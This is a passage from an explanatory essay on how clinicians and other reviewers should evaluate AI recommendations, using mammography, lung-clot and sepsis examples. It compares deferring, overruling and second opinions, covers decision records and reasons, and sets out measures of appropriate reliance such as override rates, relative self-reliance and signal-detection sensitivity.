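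Some wording persuades without giving the reviewer anything to check. "Highly characteristic", "strongly recommended" and "in line with current guidelines" make advice sound firmer, but the software could use the same phrases if the finding were only a scar. Selective emphasis can also put pressure on the reviewer. If the software gives three reasons for a recall and leaves out the one against it, the explanation can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

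Developers address the problem in general terms in the documents they have published on how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence and reasoning, and to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to express uncertainty where it matters and not to steer users towards the model's own agenda.

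These are sensible aims, but they mainly rule out dishonesty and manipulation. A model could meet them and still give a clear, well-argued case for a wrong diagnosis. Whether its explanations inform or persuade depends on the reader and the task as well as the model, so a hospital can find out only by testing them on its own radiologists, with both correct and incorrect advice.

If a hospital keeps the radiologist there to catch errors, persuasive explanations work against that purpose. They can be defended when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, because patients would benefit if she accepted its advice more often. In the skin study, written explanations improved lay people's average accuracy.

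### One recommendation, rewritten

The software might present the patch to the radiologist like this if its developer had given little thought to her review. The details and figures in both versions are invented.

> A highly suspicious lesion was detected in the left breast (confidence 94%). Its irregular margins and increased density are characteristic of malignancy, in line with current guidelines. Immediate recall is strongly recommended.

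A better version gives her more to check:

> The AI suggests considering recall for a 9 mm patch in the upper outer part of the left breast, boxed on both views. The evidence for recall is that fine lines radiate from the patch's edge on view 1 and that it does not appear on the 2024 scan. The evidence against is that it looks much fainter on view 2, and scars change between views more often than tumours do. The AI has not examined the biopsy, surgery or pathology records. [Open records] In testing, 95 of 100 boxes were correct in ordinary tissue, and 60 of 100 were correct over old scars.

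| What changed | What the radiologist can now check |
|---|---|
| The position and size replace "in the left breast" | Whether the box marks the spot that worried her or a different one |
| Two specific findings replace "characteristic of malignancy" | Whether the lines are there on view 1, and whether the 2024 scan is clear at that spot |
| The software gives evidence against a recall | Whether the patch really fades on view 2 |
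| It lists the records it did not examine and links to them | Whether the woman has had a biopsy, and whether it was at the same place |
| Test results for two kinds of tissue replace "confidence 94%" | Which result applies to this woman, once she has seen the record |
| "In line with current guidelines" is gone | Nothing is lost, because the phrase named no guideline; a relevant one would need a link to the passage |
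| "Consider recall" replaces "immediate recall is strongly recommended" | Nothing new, but the wording no longer adds pressure that the evidence doesn't justify |

The better version takes perhaps 15 seconds longer to read. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants took 36 seconds per image with no explanation and 43 with text and a heat map. The extra time would add up for a service that reads hundreds of scans a day. The service could show the full version only for boxes that the radiologist hadn't already marked, or show only the first line and the link and let her open the rest. If it has to cut something, it should keep the link to the records, because the biopsy report is the only item here that could settle whether the patch is a scar.

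## Deciding to approve, adapt or decline a recommendation

A biopsy report can settle whether a patch is a scar because that is a question of fact. Many treatment decisions depend on more than facts, and a reviewer who has read everything on the screen may still have to decide what to do when the advice differs from her own view.

Pozzi and colleagues built the lung-clot case to show how such a disagreement can arise. The patient comes to the emergency department suddenly short of breath, with mild chest pain and a racing heart. They have bled before and fear blood thinners. Doctors usually prescribe these drugs because untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but the evidence is mixed for clots this small, and this patient also has kidney disease. The hospital's AI system recommends a full dose. It has been in use there for over five years and performs about as well as the hospital's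 doctors. Dr Parker sees a stable patient and prefers monitoring.

The reviewer can approve, adapt or decline the recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues sort earlier proposals for handling disagreements between a doctor and an AI into three approaches: the doctor defers to the AI, overrules it, or asks a second doctor.

### The case for deferring

The best argument for deferring to AI advice is arithmetical. Suppose a radiologist must recall or clear 1,000 women with difficult scans. She is right 80% of the time on her own, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 260 scans, and the software will be right on 180 of these and the radiologist on 80. She will get 800 scans right if she always keeps her own answer and 900 if she always takes the software's.

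Bjerring and Busch think a doctor ought to align her verdict with a superior AI system's, but they don't welcome this result because they believe it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch also allow that a doctor's practical know-how might excuse her for departing from the advice, but she would still have to justify doing so.

Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens as defenders of deference, which fits them less well. Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, and they say that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from several experts. But their 2020 paper, *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argues overall that using these algorithms involves trade-offs in both knowledge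 and ethics. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes them asking how much weight a clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis, which suggests they don't think she should simply adopt it.

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often overstate how accurate medical AI is in practice. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a lung-cancer tool's accuracy can vary between hospitals. One of the tool's models predicts whether immunotherapy will control a patient's disease. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 on test patients from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 0.55 on 251 patients from the University of Chicago. Prelaj and colleagues think differences between the patients probably explain the drop. A Chicago doctor who deferred to the model because of the 0.71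 would have been relying on predictions only slightly better than chance. Physicians did make better predictions with the tool in a usability study of 100 patients, but 80 of those patients came from the original hospitals.

The arithmetic also works only when there is a right answer. Nobody can say the system in the lung-clot case is right about doses 90% of the time, because guidelines leave the choice of dose to the doctor. And Dr Parker has to explain the treatment to a frightened patient, who is unlikely to accept "the computer is usually right" as a reason to risk another bleed.

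### The case for overruling

Laws and ethical guidelines commonly require that a human be able to overrule an AI system. This keeps an identifiable person responsible and gives her a chance to stop the AI's errors. The requirement is also popular. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2022 survey of 833 students, found that 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm's in a dispute about treatment, while only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

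Pozzi and colleagues object that doctors are given the power to overrule the AI but no guidance on when to use it. A doctor can overrule the AI because she has information it lacks, or because she dislikes algorithms. In the example of the 1,000 scans, generally preferring the radiologist's answer would result in 100 fewer correct decisions. As Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge, no serious guideline tells doctors to overrule the AI every time they disagree with it, but telling them to do so "when necessary" gives them little help in deciding whether a particular case requires it.

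Pozzi and colleagues take their example of a harmful refusal from outside medicine. In 2015, a human overruled the computerised safety system of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, and five people were seriously injured. They could find little research on patients harmed because a doctor wrongly overruled an AI system, possibly because few are harmed or because nobody has looked.

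### The case for a second opinion

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis made by the doctor in charge, she must ask another doctor. If the system confirms her diagnosis, she doesn't need to do anything more.

Kempt and Nagel start from what two doctors do when they disagree. They exchange reasons until one persuades the other, or until they see what evidence is missing. An AI system can't take part in this exchange, so a doctor who disagrees with it can neither confirm its diagnosis nor properly explain why she rejects it. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor who consults a respected colleague, who gives a different diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. They argue that she shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's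 record was, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

The example of the 1,000 scans supports them up to a point. If a second radiologist, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, decides the 260 disputed scans, she will get 208 of them right. That raises the total to 928, compared with 900 for deferring to the software, but requires 260 extra readings. Disputed scans are probably harder than average, though, and two people with the same training may misread the same ones. If she is right on fewer than 180 of the 260, or 69%, the hospital would do better to defer to the software.

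A human colleague may still be the right kind of check. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (October 2026) argues that a clinician's errors are largely particular to her, while an algorithm's errors affect whole groups of patients in every institution that runs the same model. A second doctor who forms her view without seeing the software's output could therefore catch an error that a second hospital with the same software would repeat. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), radiologists' agreement with one another about whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance, where 1 is complete agreement. Some of that rise may come from better reading, and some from following the same advice.

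In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short piece on the same proposal, Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor might get around their rule by looking at the machine's diagnosis first and fitting her own to it. No disagreement would appear, so nobody would call a colleague. One remedy they suggest is software that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

For the lung clot, the rule has other drawbacks. Treatment works only if it starts promptly, and the patient may not be able to wait for a second doctor. That doctor might also suggest a third course, such as a drug that dissolves the clot, leaving Dr Parker with three options. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. They are probably right, but Dr Parker still needs somewhere to start. Drawing on their analysis, she can first ask what the disagreement is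 about.

### Evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues trace disagreements to differences in evidence, in the weight given to it, and in values. To illustrate with invented figures for the lung clot, suppose Dr Parker believes that a full dose would cut this patient's risk of another serious clot from 4% to 1% and raise the risk of a serious bleed from 2% to 6%.

The AI may lack some of Dr Parker's evidence. If it worked mainly from the scan and didn't account for the earlier bleed, it might put the risk of bleeding on a full dose at 3%. On that estimate, treating 100 such patients prevents three clots and causes one extra bleed, so a full dose looks like an easy choice. She and the AI might make the same recommendation if they had the same facts. To decline the advice for this reason, she should name the missing fact and confirm that the system didn't have it. If the system did have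 it, the estimate may already allow for the bleed, in which case she would be counting it twice. When the software accepts corrections, the simplest response is to enter the missing fact and see whether the advice changes.

They may also have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Suppose the AI's data included the earlier bleed, and it estimates the risk on a full dose at 4%, while Dr Parker estimates 6%. She then needs a reason for her higher figure. One might be that the system compares this patient, who has kidney disease, with stable and otherwise healthy people. A general impression that old patients bleed easily would be a weaker reason, especially if the hospital had tested the system on many old patients. A second opinion helps most with this kind of dispute, because a colleague can question how Dr Parker reached her figure.

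Finally, they may agree on every risk. Suppose the AI also estimates that a full dose lowers the risk of a clot from 4% to 1% and raises the risk of a bleed from 2% to 6%. Treating 100 patients then prevents three clots and causes four bleeds, so a full dose is better only if a clot is more than 1.33 times as bad as a bleed. Someone who considers them equally bad should refuse the full dose, and someone who considers a clot twice as bad should accept it. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both choices are cautious, since one guards against clots and the other against bleeding. The AI's recommendation implies that a clot is worse by at least a third, even if nobody who built the system chose that ratio.

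The patient has a better claim than Dr Parker or the developer to decide how to weigh a clot against a bleed, since the patient will live with either one. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) warns that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an AI system when they aren't equipped to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask the patient whether the risk of bleeding is 4% or 6%, but Dr Parker can still ask which outcome the patient dreads more. Someone who has already had a serious bleed knows more about that than the doctor does.

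The patient's answer can still rest on a mistake. A patient who believes that half of all people on blood thinners bleed should hear the real figures before stating a preference. The patient also has to know that the clot exists and what could happen without treatment. Otherwise Dr Parker's refusal would rest on a preference formed without weighing the danger of the clot.

| What they disagree about | What an informed refusal states | What should change her mind |
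|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The fact the AI lacked, its source, and how she knows the AI lacked it | Finding that the fact is wrong, or that the AI had already used it |
| Weight | Why the evidence counts for more or less in this patient than in those on whom developers tested the AI | Good test results for patients like this one, or a colleague's better argument |
| Values | The risks of each option, which outcome matters more, and to whom | The patient choosing differently after hearing the risks |

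Sometimes a doctor is uneasy about a recommendation but can't fill in any of these rows. Pozzi and colleagues defend the "gut feeling" that doctors develop over years of caring for patients, and criticise advocates of deference for ranking it below an algorithm's output. An experienced doctor's unease is a reason to examine the patient again or call a colleague. But until she can say what prompted it, other people can't tell it apart from dislike of the software, and she may not be able to either. If there is no time to find out, she should do whatever is easiest to reverse. That may mean monitoring a stable patient for a few hours, or following the advice in an emergency.

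### Adapting the recommendation

Dr Parker could also prescribe a shorter course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues don't regard this as overruling the AI, because without its advice she would have given no drugs. To see when the shorter course makes sense, suppose, again with invented figures, that it leaves a 2% risk of a clot and a 3% risk of a bleed.

| Option | Clots per 100 patients | Bleeds per 100 patients | Best if a clot is |
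|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 4 | 2 | Less than half as bad as a bleed |
| Short course | 2 | 3 | Between half as bad and three times as bad |
| Full dose | 1 | 6 | More than three times as bad |

The short course leads to two fewer clots and one more bleed than monitoring, and to one more clot and three fewer bleeds than a full dose. It is therefore the best option over a wide range of values, and Dr Parker could choose it without finding out exactly how much worse the patient considers a clot than a bleed.

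A compromise isn't always this good. If the short course left a 3.5% risk of a clot and a 5% risk of a bleed, it wouldn't be the best option for any patient, whatever their values, because it would carry most of the full dose's bleeding risk and give little of its protection. A doctor who compromises to avoid rejecting the software's recommendation could choose a treatment worse than either of the original proposals.

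Doctors often adapt AI advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) an AI system recommended. The researchers picked moments when the system's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

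Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either took it whole or rejected it whole. The other twelve took some parts and changed or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One of them had decided to follow advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added them. Another would have given fluids first, then a vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. Negotiators rated the advice's usefulness at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the others.

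The experiment can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knows what the best treatment for these patients would have been. In 36 of the decisions made with AI advice, the clinician departed from the choice that most senior doctors had made without it. Only six of those fully matched the AI's recommendation, and the other 30 matched neither. Some of the 30 may have combined the best of both, but following the AI on only fluids or only vasopressors may be risky. It valued the two as a pair, so its developers' tests provide little evidence about how patients do when they get only half of what it recommended.

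An adapted recommendation therefore needs its own justification. Dr Parker can't cite the AI's record to support the short course, since the AI recommended something else. Likewise, an engineer who accepts a coding agent's plan but deletes its third step has to reread the whole changed plan, because the fourth step may depend on the third.

Some clinicians in the sepsis experiment wanted more evidence before deciding. Eleven of the 24 mentioned bedside checks, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Such a check takes a few minutes and could settle a disagreement that more reasoning about the existing data would not.

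### When the reviewer and the AI agree

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor whose diagnosis the AI confirms needs to do nothing more. They say that, without a disagreement, she has no reason to think she might be mistaken. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and until they compare their reasons, neither knows whether the other's conclusion supports her own. A doctor who treats an AI's output as confirmation should likewise be able to say why it confirms her diagnosis.

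Suppose Dr Parker had agreed to the full dose because she read the clot as large, while the AI had recommended the same dose after classifying the clot as small. One of them must have misread the scan, but a record of only their matching recommendations would not show this. If the full dose is wrong for this patient, the AI's recommendation will make Dr Parker more confident in a treatment she chose by misreading the scan.

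The value of a reviewer's agreement depends on how the reviewer reached it. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the radiologist decided before she saw the software's answer. She and the software agreed on 740 scans and were both right on 720 of those, or 97%. If she saw the advice first, she might instead endorse 98% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones.

| For 1,000 scans | She decides first | She sees the advice first |
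|---|---|---|
| She and the software agree | 740 | 962 |
| They agree and are right | 720 | 882 |
| They agree and are wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 97% | 92% |

The software alone is right 90% of the time, so a radiologist's agreement adds almost no evidence that its answer is correct if she has already seen that answer. She and the software now agree on four times as many wrong answers. The rate of agreement has risen from 74% to 96%, so a hospital that looked only at that rate would think things had improved.

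Even the 97% is optimistic, because it assumes independent errors. We can check it against data on skin cancer. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to a critique of the group's earlier experiment, gives figures for 109 clinicians who classified images of skin as melanoma or harmless moles. They first judged the images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's advice and explanations. Of 1,508 first diagnoses, 1,003 agreed with the advice the AI would later give, and 853 of those (85%) were right.

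The clinicians' and the AI's errors in Wies and colleagues' study appear not to have been independent, although Wies and colleagues describe them that way because the clinicians gave their first diagnoses without advice. The clinicians were wrong in 34% of these diagnoses and the AI in 20%. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 100 times, but they were both wrong 150 times. The most likely explanation is that some moles look so much like melanomas that both clinicians and AI misdiagnose them. Deciding first keeps the advice from influencing the reviewer, but the reviewer and the AI can still misjudge the same misleading image.

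When the clinicians later saw the AI repeat their mistake, they kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of the 150 cases. More surprisingly, in 58 of the 853 cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's were both right, the clinician switched to a wrong one. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have made the clinicians distrust the AI's advice. Some may also have switched because people don't always give the same answer when they see the same image twice, weeks apart.

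Jongsma and Sand argue from the symmetry between agreement and disagreement that if a disagreement with the AI requires a second doctor, an agreement does too. AI would then make diagnosis slower, which they count as a reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule. But doctors can be required to have a reason for agreeing without being required to call a colleague. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the radiologist or the AI is wrong in each of the 260 disagreements, while a colleague who reread the 740 agreements would find an error in one scan out of 37. It makes sense to have the colleague review the disagreements and to ask the radiologist for a reason of her own when she agrees.

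An informed approval should therefore contain as much as an informed refusal, because "I agree with the AI" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked anything. She should be able to name a finding she checked that supports the recommendation, give the strongest point against it, and explain why that point didn't change her mind. She should also know that the AI's inputs describe the person being assessed. For a different patient, Dr Parker might say that she approves the full dose because the clot is in a main artery, and that she looked for earlier bleeding and kidney disease and found neither. A caseworker who approves a recommended refusal of benefit might say that the bank statement shows savings above the limit, and that the account belongs to the applicant, not to a relative with the same name.

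### How often overrides are right

The longest record of doctors overriding software comes from drug alerts, which warn that a prescription might be unsafe. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts at a large American health centre. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings and 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function.

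The average combines two different problems. Nearly all the overrides of allergy warnings were justified, so the remedy there is better software. Most of the overridden kidney advice was sound, and the prescribers were wrong to reject it. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides of every kind could make the allergy alerts more dangerous by pressing doctors to follow warnings they were right to dismiss. The alerts came from older software that mostly applied fixed rules, so these rates may not apply to AI that gives a diagnosis.

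For such AI, the skin-cancer figures are discouraging. The clinicians' first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's advice 505 times. They kept their own view 242 times and were right in 82 of those cases (34%). They switched the other 263 times and were right in 199. Across all the diagnoses, the clinicians were right 66% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI by itself was right 80% of the time. The *JAMA* essay of August 2026 predicted this result for any task on which AI consistently does better than people. A clinic that wanted only accuracy on these images would have done better to forbid overrides.

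Reviewers may give AI advice too little weight partly because they are overconfident in their own judgement. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people underweighted AI predictions, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The same people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Reviewers can therefore rely too little on the AI and still be careless, and telling them to be more sceptical of it could worsen the under-reliance without making them more careful.

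The fracture study suggests the opposite. Its AI looked for broken bones in X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In each of 86 instances, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and reported one that wasn't there in the other 24. A majority of several radiologists is more reliable than one, so a single radiologist's overrides would probably have been right less often. Brittle bones may also look unlike most of the bones such software learns from, and human reviewers are likely to be most useful with unusual patients.

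It also matters who overrides the AI. In the skin-cancer data, 15 clinicians working alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the 39 cases where their first view conflicted with the AI's advice, that view was right 26 times. The advice seems to have harmed this group, whose errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205. But Wies and colleagues selected these clinicians by their scores on the same images. Some had probably been lucky the first time and would have done worse on a second attempt even without the AI.

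The best reply to the objection is that a reviewer can override the software in some disagreements and accept its advice in others. In the example of the 1,000 scans, she was right in only 80 of the 260 disagreements. Suppose she overrides only when she can point to a checked fact in her favour, such as a biopsy at the same spot. Suppose also that she finds such a fact in 60 of the 80 disagreements where she is right, and a misleading one in 20 of the 180 where the software is right.

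| What she does when she disagrees | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 800 |
| Accepts the software's answer | 900 |
| Lets an equally good colleague decide, with independent errors | 928 |
| Overrides only with a checked fact in her favour | 940 |

The 940 consists of the 720 scans on which she and the software agree and are right, the 60 on which she rightly overrides it and the 160 on which she rightly defers to it. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how well her facts separate the software's mistakes from her own. If she found a "fact" as often when she was wrong as when she was right, she would do worse than if she always deferred. No experiment described here has tested the policy in a clinic. The policy does explain how overrides can lower accuracy among people judging a photograph, who have no information that the AI lacks, and raise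 it for a radiologist who can open the patient's record.

Errors are seldom equally bad, though we have treated them that way so far. Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. A radiologist should then decline advice to recall only if she is more than 91% sure that the patch is harmless, because at 91% ten times the chance of cancer roughly equals the chance of a needless recall. If the software advises her to clear the scan, she needs much weaker grounds to override it and can do so whenever she puts the chance of cancer above 9%. The old biopsy at exactly that spot might therefore be enough for her to clear the first woman, but even a faint doubt is enough to recall the second.

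## Recording decisions and measuring whether review works

A year later, an auditor finds "cleared" in one of the two women's files and "recalled" in the other. Both decisions went against the software, but the files don't show whether the radiologist had checked the biopsy report or guessed. The auditor can't judge either sign-off without knowing how the radiologist reached it. Judging whether review works across the whole service requires results from many cases with known correct answers.

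### What the record should contain

For the woman with the scar, a useful record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| First view | 10:02. Patch in left breast, probably benign, about a 10% chance of cancer |
| Advice as shown | 10:03. "Consider recall", with the box, the full explanation and the software's version number |
| What she opened | 10:04. 2024 scan and 2025 pathology report |
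| Decision | 10:06. Cleared, against the advice |
| Reason | Benign biopsy at the same spot in 2025, which the software had not read. The patch is missing from the 2024 scan because the biopsy came later |
| Outcome | To follow: her next screening result, or any cancer found sooner |

From these entries, the auditor can see that the reviewer doubted the patch was cancer before she saw the advice, that she found a fact the software lacked, and that she addressed the strongest evidence for a recall. The software can log everything except her first view and her reason, so the record needn't take her long. The software should lock her first view before it shows the advice, so that she can't change her entry to match.

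The hospital should save the advice exactly as she saw it. If it runs the software again for the audit, a newer version may draw a different box, and a language model may explain the same box differently.

Some errors take much longer to discover than others. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests show the mistake within weeks, but if she clears a woman with cancer, the hospital may not find out until the tumour causes symptoms. A caseworker's wrongful refusal may come to light only if the applicant appeals. A service that counts only the errors it hears about will therefore miss many of the most harmful ones.

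The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, advises organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. For work that AI systems produce inside AI companies, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording what kind of human review each output had, how far AI helped with that review, and how long any defect took to surface. AI's part in the review matters outside AI companies too. If another model summarised the file for a caseworker, the auditor needs to see that summary, because the caseworker may have read nothing else.

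### Why reason fields fill with empty phrases

A hospital can require the radiologist to type a reason for her decision before she closes a case. But the software can easily check only that the field contains text, and she can get to the next case faster by typing "agree with AI" than by writing a real reason. Most scans in a session give her nothing unusual to report. If nobody reads the reasons, she gains nothing from writing a careful one. She also writes the reason after she has decided, so even a detailed one may be something she thought of later.

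The evidence for this account is indirect. Permission requests for running a command are also compulsory, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the dangerous ones as a session went on. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine later described a stricter rule than the one they had followed. In the CORA study, Chanda and colleagues reminded physicians each time to judge the cited passages separately from the answer, but the physicians often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. A compulsory step can lead people to look at the evidence and still judge it poorly.

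A hospital can measure how many of its written reasons are empty, which none of these results shows. It can remove the names and dates from ten reasons and ask a colleague to match them to the ten cases. Guessing gets one right on average. If the colleague gets only two or three right, the reasons contain little about the patients.

Several changes should help. The hospital can ask for a reason only when the radiologist disagrees with the software and for a random sample of agreements, so that she has fewer to write. It can ask her to link to the finding she relied on instead of describing her judgement in general terms. A language model shouldn't draft the reason for her, because a fluent paragraph about the right patient would pass the matching test even if she had never read it. A colleague should read some of the reasons each month and reply to them.

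### Two radiologists with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to measure because managers can count overrides without knowing which recommendations were right, but by itself it doesn't show whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose the software recommends whether to recall or clear each of 1,000 women and is wrong about 50 of them. Dr Shah and Dr Lind each review all 1,000 and override 50.

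| | Dr Shah | Dr Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 980 | 910 |

The software alone would have been right 950 times, so Dr Shah prevents 30 errors overall and Dr Lind adds 40. Dr Lind does only slightly better than chance, since someone who overrode 50 recommendations at random would catch two or three of the wrong ones. Yet both doctors have the same override rate, which equals the software's error rate and could look ideal to a manager.

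*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely accuracy can vary among reviewers who follow AI advice equally often. If software gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a reviewer follows seven, her final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she follows.

A very high override rate is more informative, because it can show that review is making decisions worse. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer does worse than the software alone if she follows less than a certain share of its advice. That share is twice the software's accuracy minus 100%, or 90% for software that is right 95% of the time. A radiologist who overrides more than 100 of the 1,000 recommendations must therefore do worse than the software, even if she catches all 50 of its errors. A hospital can use the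 override rate to detect this, but a rate within the limit is not evidence that review works.

Final accuracy can mislead as well. In another example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the software is right 70% of the time, and two explanations each raise reviewers' accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, reviewers catch every error but reject more than half of the right advice. With the other, they follow 90% of the advice and are wrong every time they override it. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the first group needs help recognising good advice and the second needs help recognising bad advice.

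### Measuring how people change their minds

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that compare a person's answers before and after the advice.

> Relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
>
> Relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

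A hospital has to report both AI reliance and self-reliance, because a reviewer who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one who never changes her mind scores the reverse.

In the CORA study, physicians were wrong at first in 171 cases where CORA was right, and corrected themselves in 110. Their relative AI reliance was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%. They were right at first in 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and kept their answer in 31. Their relative self-reliance was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. The second figure is less certain because it rests on fewer cases, and its 95% interval runs from 51% to 78%. It also averages two very different groups, since physicians kept only 8 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice.

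Calculating either figure requires the physician's answer from before she saw the advice. If she and CORA both end up with the right answer, she may have learned it from CORA or known it already. If both end up wrong, the advice may have misled her, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference also matters ethically, because she gave up a right answer only if the advice misled her.

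The two measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. In the CORA study, that excludes 517 of the 736 decisions. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that both were wrong in 44 of these, and that the physician never went on to reach the right answer. Some of these 44 cases were probably false confirmation, though on a multiple-choice question the physician and CORA could also have picked different wrong answers. A hospital that reported only the two measures would miss all 44.

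Two similar scores above 60% also don't prove that people relied on the AI well. Chanda and colleagues place the physicians' reliance in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant". Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a person relies appropriately if she and the AI together do better than either does alone. The physicians fell short of that standard because, by the study's counts, they were right in 82.6% of decisions with CORA's help, while CORA itself was right in 87.5% (644 of 736).

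Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time, to get enough wrong advice to study. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people corrected 38.9% of their errors, compared with 29.6% without the highlights. When the advice was wrong, they kept 69.5% of their right answers, compared with 71.9% without the highlights, a difference that chance could explain. Final accuracy was similar in both groups (56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without), so measuring accuracy alone would have revealed little of the change. However, people may treat an AI that is rarely wrong differently from one that is wrong half the time.

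Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real reviewers never answer before seeing the AI's advice, and that those who do may anchor on their own answer. When reviewers see the advice first, a hospital can still report the share of wrong recommendations they caught and the share of right ones they accepted, as for Dr Shah and Dr Lind, but it can't tell how many of the missed errors the software caused.

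### Sensitivity and threshold

Dr Lind may catch few errors because she can't tell right boxes from wrong ones, or because she wants overwhelming evidence before she overrides the AI. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

Suppose each recommendation makes the radiologist suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, but some correct ones make her more suspicious than some wrong ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong recommendations and of correct ones, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). If d′ is zero, she can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Her threshold is how suspicious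 she must be before she overrides a recommendation.

A hospital can estimate sensitivity from two shares:

> d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Dr Shah overrides 80% of wrong recommendations and about 1% of right ones, for a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−2.31), or 3.15. Dr Lind overrides 10% and 4.7%, for a sensitivity of −1.28 − (−1.67), or 0.39. Dr Lind's main problem is therefore low sensitivity. If her manager urged her to override more often, most of the extra overrides would be mistakes. She needs better evidence, more time or more training.

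Two other radiologists might both have a sensitivity of 2 but different thresholds for rejecting a recommendation. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the radiologist with the higher threshold catches 25 of them and rejects 22 correct recommendations. The one with the lower threshold catches 42 and rejects 151 correct ones. They are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the lower threshold serves patients better only if accepting a wrong recommendation is at least seven or eight times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

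The best threshold also depends on how good the software is. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person who is about as accurate as the AI should lean neither towards accepting its advice nor towards rejecting it, while someone less accurate should lean towards accepting it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person should also use a different threshold when the system gives an alert than when it doesn't. A breast-screening service should therefore report its figures separately for advice to recall and advice to clear.

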